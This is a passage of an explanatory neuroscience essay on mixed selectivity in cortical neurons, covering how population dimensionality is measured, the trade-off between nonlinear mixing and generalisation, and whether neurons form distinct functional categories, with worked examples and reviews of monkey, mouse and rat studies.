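If the monkeys depend on these extra dimensions, the dimensionality should be lower when they make mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task. They used the 121 neurons with enough error trials and kept the numbers of correct and error trials nearly equal. The recall task has 12 conditions, so the dimensionality could be at most 12. The estimate was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

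The monkeys apparently still remembered the objects on error trials, because a decoder trained on correct trials identified the first and second objects just as well on error trials. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when the researchers subtracted the part of each neuron's response that a sum of separate effects could explain, but it almost disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead. Changes in average firing rate, in the variability of single neurons or in the number of conditions to which neurons responded did not explain the result.

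This is the study's most striking finding because it links the nonlinear part of the activity to behaviour while the information about the objects stays intact. But the link is a correlation, and a lapse of attention, for example, could both weaken the nonlinear responses and cause the mistake. It is also unclear why recalling two objects in order should require so many dimensions, since a linear readout can identify each object from an additive code. Rigotti and colleagues answer that a circuit has to produce the right internal activity at every step, which may require many more input-output functions than the final behaviour suggests. This is plausible, but their recordings do not test it.

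The analysis has other limits. The researchers combined neurons from different recording sessions as if they had recorded them together. This discards the noise correlations between neurons, which can considerably help or harm a readout, though a check suggested that they made little difference to decoding here. For populations of more than 237 neurons, the researchers made artificial neurons by swapping the names of the objects in real recordings, so that a neuron preferring object C could also serve as one preferring object A. They verified that the swapping did not create extra dimensions, but it assumes that the brain treats the four objects alike. And because the task changed only between blocks, a slow change in a neuron's responsiveness could be mistaken for an interaction between task and object. The error analysis avoids this problem by using only the recall task.

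Some later work intervened in the brain directly, using amphetamine. According to Fusi and colleagues, moderate doses made the high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity easier to separate, and higher doses made them harder to separate. But a drug changes many things at once, so these results are weak evidence about mixed neurons in particular.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) provides more specific evidence from mice running through a virtual maze. The rewarded direction depended on an exclusive-or of a remembered cue and a visible one. The researchers used light to silence different areas of the cortex and found that the mice needed a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas, especially when they had to combine the two cues. Some neurons in this network responded to only one trial type, and relatively few of them were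 enough to represent the rewarded direction accurately. But silencing an area also silences its pure and linear mixed neurons, so the experiment shows that the mice needed these areas, but not that they needed the nonlinear mixed neurons in them.

These mouse neurons also show how much a neuron's role depends on the others. If one neuron responds only when *a* alone is 1 and another only when *b* alone is 1, a readout can compute the exclusive-or by adding their responses. The readout then needs neither neuron *ab* nor any negative weights.

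### Recordings with little nonlinear mixing

Christos Constantinidis's laboratory has found much less nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, compared recordings from monkeys before and after they learned to compare two stimuli separated by a delay. Before training, the monkeys only watched the stimuli. Afterward, they reported whether the stimuli matched in location in one task, in shape in another, and in both in a third. The study counted a neuron as nonlinear mixed if the effect of the second stimulus's location or shape on the neuron's response depended significantly on whether that stimulus matched the first.

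| Task and period | Nonlinear mixed before training | Nonlinear mixed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Location, during second stimulus | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Location, during following delay | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Shape, during second stimulus | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Shape, during following delay | 4.2% | 4.6% |

The increases were significant for location but not for shape. The test used a significance level of 0.05, so about 5% of neurons would pass it by chance even if none mixed the variables. There may therefore have been hardly any nonlinear mixing of this kind in the shape task. Over the same training, the share of neurons with pure selectivity during the shape task's delay rose from 9.0% to 22.6%.

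Mixing was not more common in a harder task either. When the monkeys had to remember both shape and location, 4.4% of neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity during the second stimulus, compared with 4.1% when only shape mattered. In the location task, the strength of nonlinear mixing did not differ detectably between correct and error trials. Selectivity for location was stronger on error trials, which Dang and colleagues suggest may reflect irrelevant information taking up memory.

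The comparison of correct and error trials is weak evidence against Rigotti and colleagues. Many neurons contributed only a few error trials, so the comparison had to use equally few correct trials. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison had little statistical power and that mixing was already so low on correct trials that it could hardly fall further. The low percentages after training are harder to dismiss because they come from more than a thousand neurons in each of the two simpler tasks.

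A second study from the same laboratory reached a similar conclusion. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, recorded 404 prefrontal and 654 parietal neurons in two monkeys that compared the locations of two stimuli. They tested whether a neuron's tuning to location changed between the first stimulus and the second. Tuning changed nonlinearly in 8.7% of the prefrontal neurons and 4.4% of the parietal ones. Again, correct and error trials did not differ appreciably. In the prefrontal cortex, however, nonlinear mixing became stronger within a session as the monkeys' performance improved, which suggests some connection with learning.

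In these experiments, whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on the choice of variables. Whether two stimuli match is a nonlinear combination of them. With two possible locations, "match" is the negation of exclusive-or. A neuron that responds to every match and to no mismatch counted as purely selective in the 2020 study, because match was one of the variables. If the variables had been the first location and the second location, the same neuron would have counted as nonlinear mixed. Some of the neurons in the pure category may therefore be doing the mixing that the task requires. The low percentages show that few neurons combined a match signal with a particular location or shape, but they don't measure how many combined the two stimuli.

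On this reading, the two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. A monkey can perform a comparison task with some neurons that signal the answer and others that signal the stimuli, without representing every combination. But this also counts against the view that any complex task produces population activity with nearly the maximum number of dimensions.

### How a circuit could produce the mixing

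If neurons receive inputs at random and respond only above a threshold, some of them will mix variables nonlinearly without any learning. Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, one of the first artificial networks that learned, used this idea. It had a layer of randomly connected units whose mixed responses let a linear readout separate the inputs. In *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties* (2017), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues returned to the two-object memory task to test whether random connections are enough to explain the mixing in the prefrontal cortex.

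They analysed the 90 neurons that had at least ten trials in every condition and fired more than one spike per second on average. Of these, 77 had pure selectivity for at least one variable and 46 had nonlinear mixed selectivity for some combination. All but one of these 46 were also selective for a single variable, so mixed neurons in this task usually had a main preference that other variables modified. Each neuron was tested for mixed selectivity four times, once for each pair of variables and once for all three. If the tests were independent, about 19% of neurons would have passed at least one by chance, compared with the 51% that did.

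Lindsay and colleagues then built a model in which groups of input neurons represent the task and the two objects. Each model prefrontal neuron received random connections from a quarter of the inputs and responded nonlinearly to their sum. With noise matched to the recordings, the model neurons showed significantly less nonlinear mixing than the real ones.

A simplified version with two variables helps explain why. Suppose that switching on the first variable raises a neuron's input by 1 and switching on the second raises it by 3. The input in the four conditions is then 0, 1, 3 and 4 above its lowest level. If the neuron's threshold lies between 1 and 3, the neuron fires whenever the second variable is on and has pure selectivity. If the threshold lies between 3 and 4, the neuron fires in only one condition and has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The range of thresholds that gives pure selectivity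 is twice as wide, so pure selectivity withstands more noise. In general, pure selectivity is more robust whenever one variable's effect is more than twice the other's. Lindsay and colleagues calculate that this is true in 59% of cases when the connection strengths are random.

They then added a simple form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections that are already effective. For each neuron, they strengthened the connections from the few input groups that drove it most and weakened the rest, keeping the total connection strength constant. This often made the effects of different variables more equal, which favours mixing. After learning, the model matched the recordings in how much its neurons mixed variables and in several other respects, including how broadly they responded across conditions.

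The model predicts that mixing increases as animals learn a task. In their 2020 study, Dang and colleagues found this increase for location but not for shape, so the prediction has only partial support. A good fit also does not show that the brain uses the model's learning rule, since other rules might have produced the same statistics.

### What mixing costs

A readout that can produce every possible split needs to learn more from experience. With an additive code, the difference in activity between *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 is the same whatever the value of *b*, so a readout that learns to recognise *a* while *b* is 1 will also work when *b* is 0. Nonlinear mixing can prevent this generalisation from some conditions to others. In the extreme case, where each neuron responds to only one combination of *a* and *b*, the neurons from which the readout learned would all be silent when *b* changed,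 and the readout would perform at chance.

The table shows the trade-off for a population of three neurons, *a*, *b* and *m* × *ab*, where *m* sets the strength of the nonlinear neuron. Each neuron again has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The second column gives the highest accuracy a linear readout can reach in all four conditions of the exclusive-or at once. The third gives the average accuracy of a readout that learned to recognise *a* with *b* fixed at 1 and was then tested with *b* at 0.

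| Strength of nonlinear neuron, *m* | Exclusive-or | Recognising *a* in the new context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 95% |
| 1 | 79% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |

As mixing gets stronger, the readout gets better at the exclusive-or and worse at generalising. Up to a strength of 0.5, it improves considerably on the exclusive-or and gets only slightly worse in the new context. At a strength of 2, it relies so heavily on the nonlinear neuron that it usually fails to recognise *a* when that neuron is silent.

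Barak, Rigotti and Fusi studied this trade-off in a 2013 paper and related it to sparseness, which is high when each neuron responds in only a small fraction of conditions. Very sparse response patterns overlap little, so different conditions are easy to tell apart, but training a readout on one condition helps it little with others. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a review of the fly brain region used to learn about smells, describes the same problem. A fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells there. If each smell activated only one of them, the fly would miss the smell whenever that cell failed to respond, and could not recognise a slightly different mixture as similar. The review suggests that the sparse but overlapping responses found in flies may balance these demands.

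When a task requires generalisation, fewer dimensions can be better. Fusi and colleagues give the example of a listener who has to judge which of two sounds is louder, where only the difference in intensity matters. A readout trained on a few noisy examples may also give weight to the overall intensity, because it happened to vary with the answer in those examples, and then make mistakes on new sounds. Reducing the activity to the one relevant dimension prevents this.

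Learning may cause such a reduction even when a task requires nonlinear mixing. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the dimensionality of monkeys' prefrontal activity fell as they learned an exclusive-or task involving colour and shape. This is possible because a neuron that signals only the correct answer has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, yet a population of such neurons varies along a single axis. A nonlinear response is therefore necessary for high dimensionality but does not guarantee it.

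Linear mixed neurons avoid much of the loss of generalisation, because the effect of each variable stays the same when the others change. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, a 2025 study, examines the proposal that such neurons help the brain apply what it has learned in one situation to another. The researchers looked for them in the basolateral amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the two areas where population activity generalised for both the content of a gaze and the social state.

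The other drawback is sensitivity to noise. With all three neurons at equal strength, a readout recognises *a* on 98% of trials but computes the exclusive-or on only 79%, because the exclusive-or requires it to combine several noisy responses and give the largest weight to the nonlinear one. Noise also makes the mixing less consistent. In a model of the anterior cingulate cortex, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found that as noise increased, the number of units with complex mixed selectivity fell faster than the number selective for a single variable, and the model's performance also fell. To explain their monkeys' errors, Rigotti and colleagues similarly suggest that signals unrelated to the task may disturb nonlinear responses more than pure ones. This would explain why the objects remained decodable when the dimensionality fell.

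Yet a 2020 theoretical paper, *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argues that mixing can make a population more reliable. The effect depends on which variables are read out. Suppose two neurons signal *a* and *b* by firing 1.22 units above or below their average rates. The most similar conditions are then 2.45 units apart. Now add a third neuron that signals whether *a* and *b* are equal, and reduce each neuron's deviation from its average to 1 unit, so that the sum of the squared deviations stays the same. The most similar conditions are now 2.83 units apart, so noise is less likely to make a readout confuse them. But the signal about *a* alone falls from 1.22 units to 1, so a readout of *a* alone will make more mistakes.

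## How is the dimensionality of a population measured, and what can the number hide?

The embedding dimensionality of a population is the number of axes needed to contain its response patterns across conditions. Without noise, this equals the number of linearly independent patterns. In real recordings, noise adds a little variance along every axis, so this count would nearly always be the maximum that the number of neurons and conditions allows. Researchers therefore use measures that are less sensitive to noise. Some depend on what a linear readout can do with the activity, others on how the variance of the activity is spread over the axes, and a population can score high on one measure and low on another.

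### Counting the splits

Rigotti and colleagues based their estimate of 24 dimensions in the prefrontal cortex on the number of splits that a linear readout could produce. If that number is *N*c, the dimensionality is

*d* = log₂ *N*c

With *p* conditions there are 2^*p* splits, so *d* is at most *p*. A split counts if the readout is accurate enough on held-out trials, so the measured *d* depends on the required accuracy and the number of training trials.

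The formula's *d* can differ from the number of axes. Neurons *a* and *b* from the exclusive-or example allow 14 of 16 splits, so *d* is log₂ 14, or about 3.8. But their four points lie on a flat surface, which has two dimensions, or three if the constant counts as one. Because of the logarithm, losing the exclusive-or lowers *d* only from 4 to 3.8.

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), by Bernardi, Benna, Rigotti and colleagues, later used a version that needs no pass mark. It defines shattering dimensionality as the accuracy of a linear readout, averaged over all splits of the conditions into two equal groups. The score runs from 0.5, which is chance, to 1. But a high average can hide a split that no linear readout can get fully right. Four conditions can be split equally in three ways, which for neurons *a* and *b* correspond to *a*, *b* and their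 exclusive-or. Without noise, a linear readout is always right on the first two splits but gets at most three of the four conditions right on the exclusive-or. The population can therefore score up to 0.92 even though no linear readout can compute the exclusive-or from it.

### The participation ratio

The most common measure based on variance is the participation ratio. One first subtracts each neuron's average over the conditions, then calculates the covariance between every pair of neurons. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the resulting matrix are the variances of the activity along its principal components, a set of perpendicular axes ordered from the most variance to the least. The participation ratio is

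PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 3. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give 10²/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance lies along one axis. Adding a tiny fourth eigenvalue would hardly change either result, but it would raise a strict count of axes by one.

An axis with little variance can still matter a great deal to a readout. For neurons *a* and *b*, the participation ratio is 2. Adding neuron *ab* lets a linear readout compute the exclusive-or but raises the ratio only to 2.1, because much of its activity overlaps with that of the other two and the rest has little variance.

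Very different populations can also have the same participation ratio, as Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in a study of whole-brain activity in larval zebrafish. For example, the ratio is 3 if three axes share the variance equally, but also if one axis has 58% of the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally. According to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, the ratio typically equals the number of components that explain 70–80% of the variance. In the second population, though, the first three components explain only about 58%.

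### Spectra without a natural cut-off

One can also examine the whole list of eigenvalues, or spectrum, instead of summarising it in one number. This requires separating the variance that stimuli cause from the variance due to noise. Stringer and colleagues (2019) introduced cross-validated principal component analysis for this purpose in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice and showed each of some 2,800 natural images twice. The method finds the principal components from one set of responses, projects both sets onto them, and calculates the covariance of the two projections across images. If the noise is independent between repeats, it averages out of the covariance. For example, an axis with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4 has a total variance of 5, but the cross-validated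 estimate is 1.

The variance of the *n*th component fell roughly as 1/*n*. Natural images have a power-law spectrum of their own, but the decay persisted after the researchers removed that structure from the images, so it was not simply a property of the images. Stringer and colleagues interpreted the decay as a compromise between spreading variance evenly over many axes, which makes a code efficient, and keeping responses to very similar images from differing greatly, as they can when variance falls more slowly than 1/*n*.

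Such a spectrum has no obvious cutoff for counting dimensions. With 10,000 components, a 1/*n* spectrum has a participation ratio of 58, but the first 58 components hold only 47% of the variance, and nearly 900 are needed to reach 75%. If the same spectrum extended to a million components, the participation ratio would be 126.

In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) reanalysed the mouse data and found a different spectrum. They argue that cross-validation removes noise from the variance along each axis but not from the choice of axes, so noise can still tilt a component away from the direction in which the signal varies most. In simulations that matched the recordings, this made the spectrum seem to fall more slowly than it did. They instead derived unbiased estimators for the averages of successive powers of the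 signal eigenvalues, and looked for a spectrum that fitted the estimates. The best fit was a broken power law, in which the variance falls roughly as 1/*n*^0.5 over the first ten components and as 1/*n*^1.2 after that.

By one measure, this makes the visual cortex higher-dimensional than Stringer and colleagues thought, and by another, lower-dimensional. The participation ratio was on average 1.68 times what a 1/*n* spectrum would give, because the first ten components are similar in size. But 357 components accounted for 75% of the variance, whereas the 1/*n* law would require 902. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Pospisil and Pillow conclude that the representation is substantially lower-dimensional. They also found that the leading components were several times less noisy than the average neuron, and that models of the visual cortex predicted these components better than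 they predicted single neurons.

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) found a power law that extended over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of components. They used brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times, and counted only variance that recurred across repeats and in images they had not used to find the axes. They concluded that the dimensionality of the visual cortex is "ill-defined" and that published estimates probably reflect the number of stimuli or recording channels.

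The fitted exponent was about 1.6, though Gauthaman and colleagues warn that it depends on the estimation method and is not comparable with the figure for mice. A spectrum that falls as 1/*n*^1.6 has a participation ratio of only about 4.5, even if it continues forever. The same data can therefore support both the claim that every axis carries some signal and the claim that a handful of axes dominate. A scanner measures the pooled activity of many neurons at each point, so we can learn little from these results about how single neurons are tuned.

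### Generalising to new conditions

None of these measures shows whether a linear readout trained to decode a variable in some conditions can also decode it in others. To test this, Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear readout on some of the conditions and tested it on the rest. They averaged the accuracy over all the ways of choosing the training conditions and called this average cross-condition generalisation performance. In ordinary decoding, the training and test trials come from the same conditions.

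They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct answers earned a reward for two of the images and only avoided a delay for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once without warning. The monkeys learned to infer the change, so after seeing one or more images under the new rules, they responded better than chance to images they had not yet seen since the switch.

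Four images in two contexts give eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, reward and action. If every neuron's response were a sum of separate effects of these three variables, the eight response patterns would lie at the corners of a box, and a linear readout could separate the two groups without error in only 7 of the 35 splits.

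In the recordings, nearly all of the splits could be decoded. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 just before an image appeared and 0.88 or 0.89 after it. Bernardi and colleagues tested whether an additive code with noise could explain this by simulating one, adjusting the sides of the box to reproduce the measured generalisation scores. In all three areas, the recorded shattering dimensionality was higher than in any of 100 simulations.

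Yet readouts of some variables also generalised to new conditions. Before the image appeared, readouts of the context and the previous trial's reward did so in all three areas. Readouts of the previous action did so only in the prefrontal areas, although the action could be decoded from the hippocampus too. The activity seems to resemble a slightly distorted box, with enough nonlinear mixing to allow many splits of the conditions but not enough to prevent generalisation. After the image appeared, a readout could still identify the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but its accuracy in new conditions fell to chance.

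Bernardi and colleagues checked the method on a small artificial network they had trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Shattering dimensionality was 0.96, but only those two variables generalised significantly. The generalisation test therefore identified the variables the network had learned to report, which ordinary decoding could not do.

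The link to the monkeys' behaviour is less secure. Generalisation for context was significantly worse on error trials in all three areas, while ordinary decoding was not. But in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, generalisation fell by 0.069 and decoding by 0.063, and the drop in decoding was not significant because its uncertainty was three times as large. The results therefore do not establish that errors affect generalisation more than decoding. Walters (2020), in a commentary on *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, also asks how to distinguish context from time, since trials from the same context occurred together. A steady drift is an unlikely explanation because each session had many context switches, but the neurons may simply reflect recent events.

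A low generalisation score can also be misleading. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a readout trained to tell whether a person's position on a screen was on the left or the right. It scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the person was chasing, and 0.32 on the position of the prey they had not chosen. The second score is well below chance, meaning the readout usually chose the wrong side, so the activity did encode the unchosen prey's position, but with left and right reversed.

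### Noise, conditions and sample size

Noise makes measures based on variance overestimate dimensionality. Suppose 100 neurons share a signal that varies along a single axis with a variance of 100, and each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 1. One eigenvalue is then 101 and the other 99 are each 1, so the participation ratio is 200²/10,300, or 3.9 instead of 1. Averaging ten trials per condition lowers the ratio to 1.2. Measures based on readouts usually underestimate dimensionality, because noise makes the readout less accurate.

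The number of conditions limits the dimensionality that can be measured. Once each neuron's average response is subtracted, *p* response patterns span at most *p* − 1 dimensions, so the participation ratio in a task with eight conditions is at most 7, however many neurons one records. (Rigotti and colleagues' maximum for 24 conditions is 24, not 23, because it includes the constant.) The effective limit is often lower. Kaufman and colleagues note that neurons with smooth tuning curves respond similarly to neighbouring values of a variable, so conditions with neighbouring values are not independent and the true maximum is hard to know.

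Peiran Gao, Surya Ganguli and colleagues developed this into a general argument in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017). They estimate a task's complexity by dividing the range of each task variable by the distance over which neural activity stays similar, then multiplying the results. If a movement lasts one second and activity changes substantially only every 200 milliseconds, time contributes about five independent patterns, however finely one samples it. When the measured dimensionality is close to the task's complexity, recording more neurons will not raise the dimensionality, and only a richer task can show whether the circuit can produce higher-dimensional activity. An essay in The Transmitter reports that motor cortex activity appears higher-dimensional across a broad set of movements than in the simple reaching tasks common in the mid-2000s.

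Small samples, on the other hand, bias the participation ratio downwards. For *P* stimuli and *Q* neurons, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/PR(true)

If the true participation ratio is 50, an experiment with 200 stimuli and 100 neurons would give about 29. The bias arises because the ratio's numerator and denominator are both averages of products of responses, and in a small sample many of these products include the same stimulus or neuron twice. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over products in which the stimuli and the neurons all differ. If the experiment shows each stimulus twice, multiplying responses from different presentations also removes the bias caused by independent noise.

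In recordings from mice, monkeys and humans, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as the researchers discarded neurons or images, while the usual estimate shrank. They also applied the correction to the language model Llama 3, where every artificial neuron is available but the number of sentences may be small. The usual estimate was much too low there, although it correctly showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The correction relies on the sample being representative, and it cannot show how a population would respond to kinds of stimuli the experimenter never used.

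### How one variable can fill twelve dimensions

The number of variables that a population encodes is closer to its intrinsic dimensionality than to its embedding dimensionality, even when the latter is estimated perfectly. Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set of response patterns. A circle drawn on paper has an intrinsic dimensionality of 1 and an embedding dimensionality of 2. Bending the circle out of the page raises its embedding dimensionality but does not change its intrinsic dimensionality. According to The Transmitter's essay, researchers who call neural activity low-dimensional and those who call it high-dimensional probably do not disagree, because dimensionality has more than one definition.

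De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show how large the gap can be. Consider many neurons tuned to one circular variable, such as the direction of motion, with Gaussian tuning curves of equal width σ and evenly spaced preferred directions. The covariance of two neurons then depends only on the distance between their preferred directions. For a matrix with this structure, the principal components are sine and cosine waves around the circle, and the eigenvalues are the strengths of these waves in the covariance. With σ in radians, and leaving out a constant factor, the eigenvalue for a wave that repeats *k* times around the circle is

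λ = e^(−σ²*k*²)

Each eigenvalue occurs twice, once for the sine and once for the cosine. Narrow tuning curves change quickly with direction, so they need many of the faster waves.

| Repeats around the circle, *k* | Eigenvalue, width 0.2 radians (11°) | Eigenvalue, width 1 radian (57°) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.37 | below 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |
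| Participation ratio, all *k* | 11.7 | 2.2 |

Both populations encode one variable and consist entirely of neurons with pure selectivity, yet one has a participation ratio of about 12 and the other of about 2. For the cosine tuning that Georgopoulos and colleagues found in the motor cortex, the response patterns lie exactly in a plane, because

cos(θ − θ₀) = cos θ₀ cos θ + sin θ₀ sin θ

so each neuron's response is a weighted sum of the same two profiles plus a constant.

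The extra dimensions affect how well a readout generalises. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives the example of a readout that learns to separate the top of a ring from the bottom using only points on the left side. The readout also works on the right side if the ring is flat, but it generalises less well if the ring bends through many dimensions. Strong nonlinear mixing has the same effect.

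High dimensionality alone does not prove that neurons mix variables. Kaufman and colleagues write that high dimensionality requires nonlinear mixing, which is true if the neurons respond linearly to each variable or if each variable has only two values, as in their main example. But when a variable has many values, neurons that respond nonlinearly to it can produce high dimensionality without mixing. For example, pure neurons, which each respond to only one variable, could fill 23 dimensions if they were tuned to 24 directions of motion.

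A population's measured dimensionality can still be evidence of mixing when compared with what unmixed neurons could produce. Suppose a population encodes two independent circular variables with a tuning width of 0.2 radians. If half of the neurons are tuned to each variable, the participation ratio is 23.5, twice the value for one variable. If the mixing is nonlinear, with every neuron responding only near a particular combination of the two variables, the participation ratio is 157. De and Chaudhuri prove that with this kind of joint tuning, the number of components needed for a fixed share of the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. Rigotti and colleagues similarly compared their estimate of 24 with the limit of 8 for an additive code, a limit that already allows for any tuning to the individual objects.

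## Do neurons fall into groups that deserve labels?

The neurons in a high-dimensional population must differ, but they may or may not fall into distinct types. Suppose some neurons in the tone task respond strongly to the tone and weakly to the context, others do the opposite, and none lie in between. All of them have mixed selectivity, but they form two types that a researcher could name, so neuroscientists call the representation categorical. In a category-free representation, the relative strength of the two responses varies continuously across neurons, so any border between types is arbitrary.

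Kaufman and colleagues point out that representations with and without groups can both have few dimensions or many. If neurons fall into groups, downstream areas may read each group in one fixed way, whereas different areas could read a population without groups in different ways. The groups might also match differences in the neurons' shapes, genes or connections, which would give the labels a basis in anatomy.

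Neuroscientists disagree strongly about how common such groups are. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated 2023 workshop on the subject. Liam Paninski, a statistician who favours the category-free view, argues in the article that studies of specialised neurons have typically used a single electrode, which can miss quieter neurons nearby that respond to many things.

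### How to test for groups

To look for groups, researchers describe each neuron by a vector that lists its sensitivity to each variable. A neuron with a sensitivity of 10 to the tone and 2 to the context becomes the point (10, 2). A group of similar neurons forms a dense patch of points, separate from other patches.

A common algorithm, k-means, divides the points into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns *k* clusters whether or not the points form groups, so researchers also need a measure of how good the clusters are. The silhouette score of a point is

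*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the point's average distance from the other points in its cluster and *b* is its average distance from the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for a point in a tight, isolated cluster and close to 0 for a point on a border.

A high silhouette score is weak evidence of groups on its own. Suppose the neurons differ in only one sensitivity, which follows a single bell curve. If k-means is set to find two clusters, it splits the curve down the middle, and the average silhouette score is about 0.55 even though there are no groups. A population with the same mean and variance that does consist of two groups, centred 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the mean, scores about 0.70, and only the difference between the two scores is evidence for groups.

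Plots can mislead in the same way. Researchers often show a population as a grid of colours, with one row per neuron and the rows sorted by cluster. Sorting puts similar rows together, so blocks of colour appear even in random data. The blocks are especially convincing if the neurons vary much more in one sensitivity than in the others, or if two sensitivities tend to rise together, because k-means then cuts an elongated cloud of points into pieces along its length.

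Researchers therefore generate artificial neurons from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data. These neurons reproduce the elongated shape of the cloud but have no groups. The researchers cluster many such populations, each as large as the real one, and calculate

*z* = (score of the data − average score of the artificial populations) / standard deviation of the artificial scores

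A high *z* shows that the data are not a single Gaussian cloud. It does not quite show that there are groups, since a continuous cloud of some other shape might also produce a high *z*. A low *z* may just mean that there were too few neurons. Kaufman and colleagues warn that such tests quickly lose power as the number of coding dimensions grows, and recommend checking what size of effect a test could have detected.

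### Parietal and orbitofrontal cortex

*A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making* (2014), by David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland, is an influential study supporting the view that neurons don't fall into distinct groups. They trained rats to judge whether a series of flashes, clicks or both came at a high or a low rate, and recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex. Many neurons' responses depended on both the rat's choice and the type of stimulus. They then measured the angles between each neuron's response vector and the vectors most similar to it. These angles were about the same as for vectors pointing in random directions, whereas they would have been smaller if the neurons formed groups.

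This test can indicate groups when the data form only an elongated cloud, because it compares the data with directions spread evenly over all possibilities. That error could not have produced Raposo and colleagues' negative result, although low statistical power could have.

In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues reported the opposite result for the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in valuing options. The rats made perceptual judgements for differing rewards. The researchers clustered the neurons by their responses across the conditions, using a test that allows for elongated clouds, and found distinct groups. Each group's response profile matched a particular decision variable, such as confidence, in a simple model of the rats' choices. Neurons that send signals to the striatum, deep in the brain, mostly carried one such variable, the value the rat had integrated over time.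 This match between connection and response is a stronger reason for a label than clustering alone, because the connection identifies the cells independently of their responses.

In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in monkeys. They analysed 1,008 neurons from two animals that chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. In each of several time windows, they averaged each neuron's firing separately for nine or ten types of trial, each defined by the two offers and the choice. This gave 2,047 response profiles that varied significantly between trial types. They scaled every profile to the same length so that the clustering would depend on its shape and not on how strongly the neuron fired.

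They then grouped the profiles in two ways, once by position alone and once by assigning each profile to the nearest variable in a set chosen from ten candidates, such as the value of juice A on offer. The best set was the one whose grouping agreed most closely with the grouping by position. Onken and colleagues concluded that the representation is categorical and that the neurons encode the values of the individual offers, which juice the monkey chose, and the value of the chosen juice.

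Their method replaced an earlier test that could produce false groups or miss real ones. The earlier test compared how well two variables explained each response, and took a shortage of in-between cases as evidence for groups. Onken and colleagues simulated a population with one compact group and one long, evenly filled group shaped like a banana. When they assigned a different variable to each end of the banana, the earlier test wrongly split it in two. With a badly placed variable, the test also failed to separate the banana from the compact group.

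However, their clusters are made up of responses in particular time windows, and one neuron could contribute several responses. A neuron could in principle belong to one cluster while the offers are visible and to another after the choice, so the clusters are not necessarily fixed groups of neurons.

A group also does not necessarily correspond to one variable. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study in which rats chose between two ports after flashes and clicks indicated the probability and size of the reward at each. Neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex formed clear clusters, but a decoder could recover every task variable from every cluster. Naming a cluster after the variable that distinguishes it most would leave out the other variables it carries.

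### A survey of the mouse cortex

These studies differ in species, brain area, task and method, any of which might explain their disagreement. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a 2024 preprint by Posani, Wang and colleagues, left fewer possible explanations by applying the same tests to many brain areas in mice performing a single task. The study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, with more than 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026). The more detailed figures below come from the preprint, which had 13,733 neurons, also from 43 regions.

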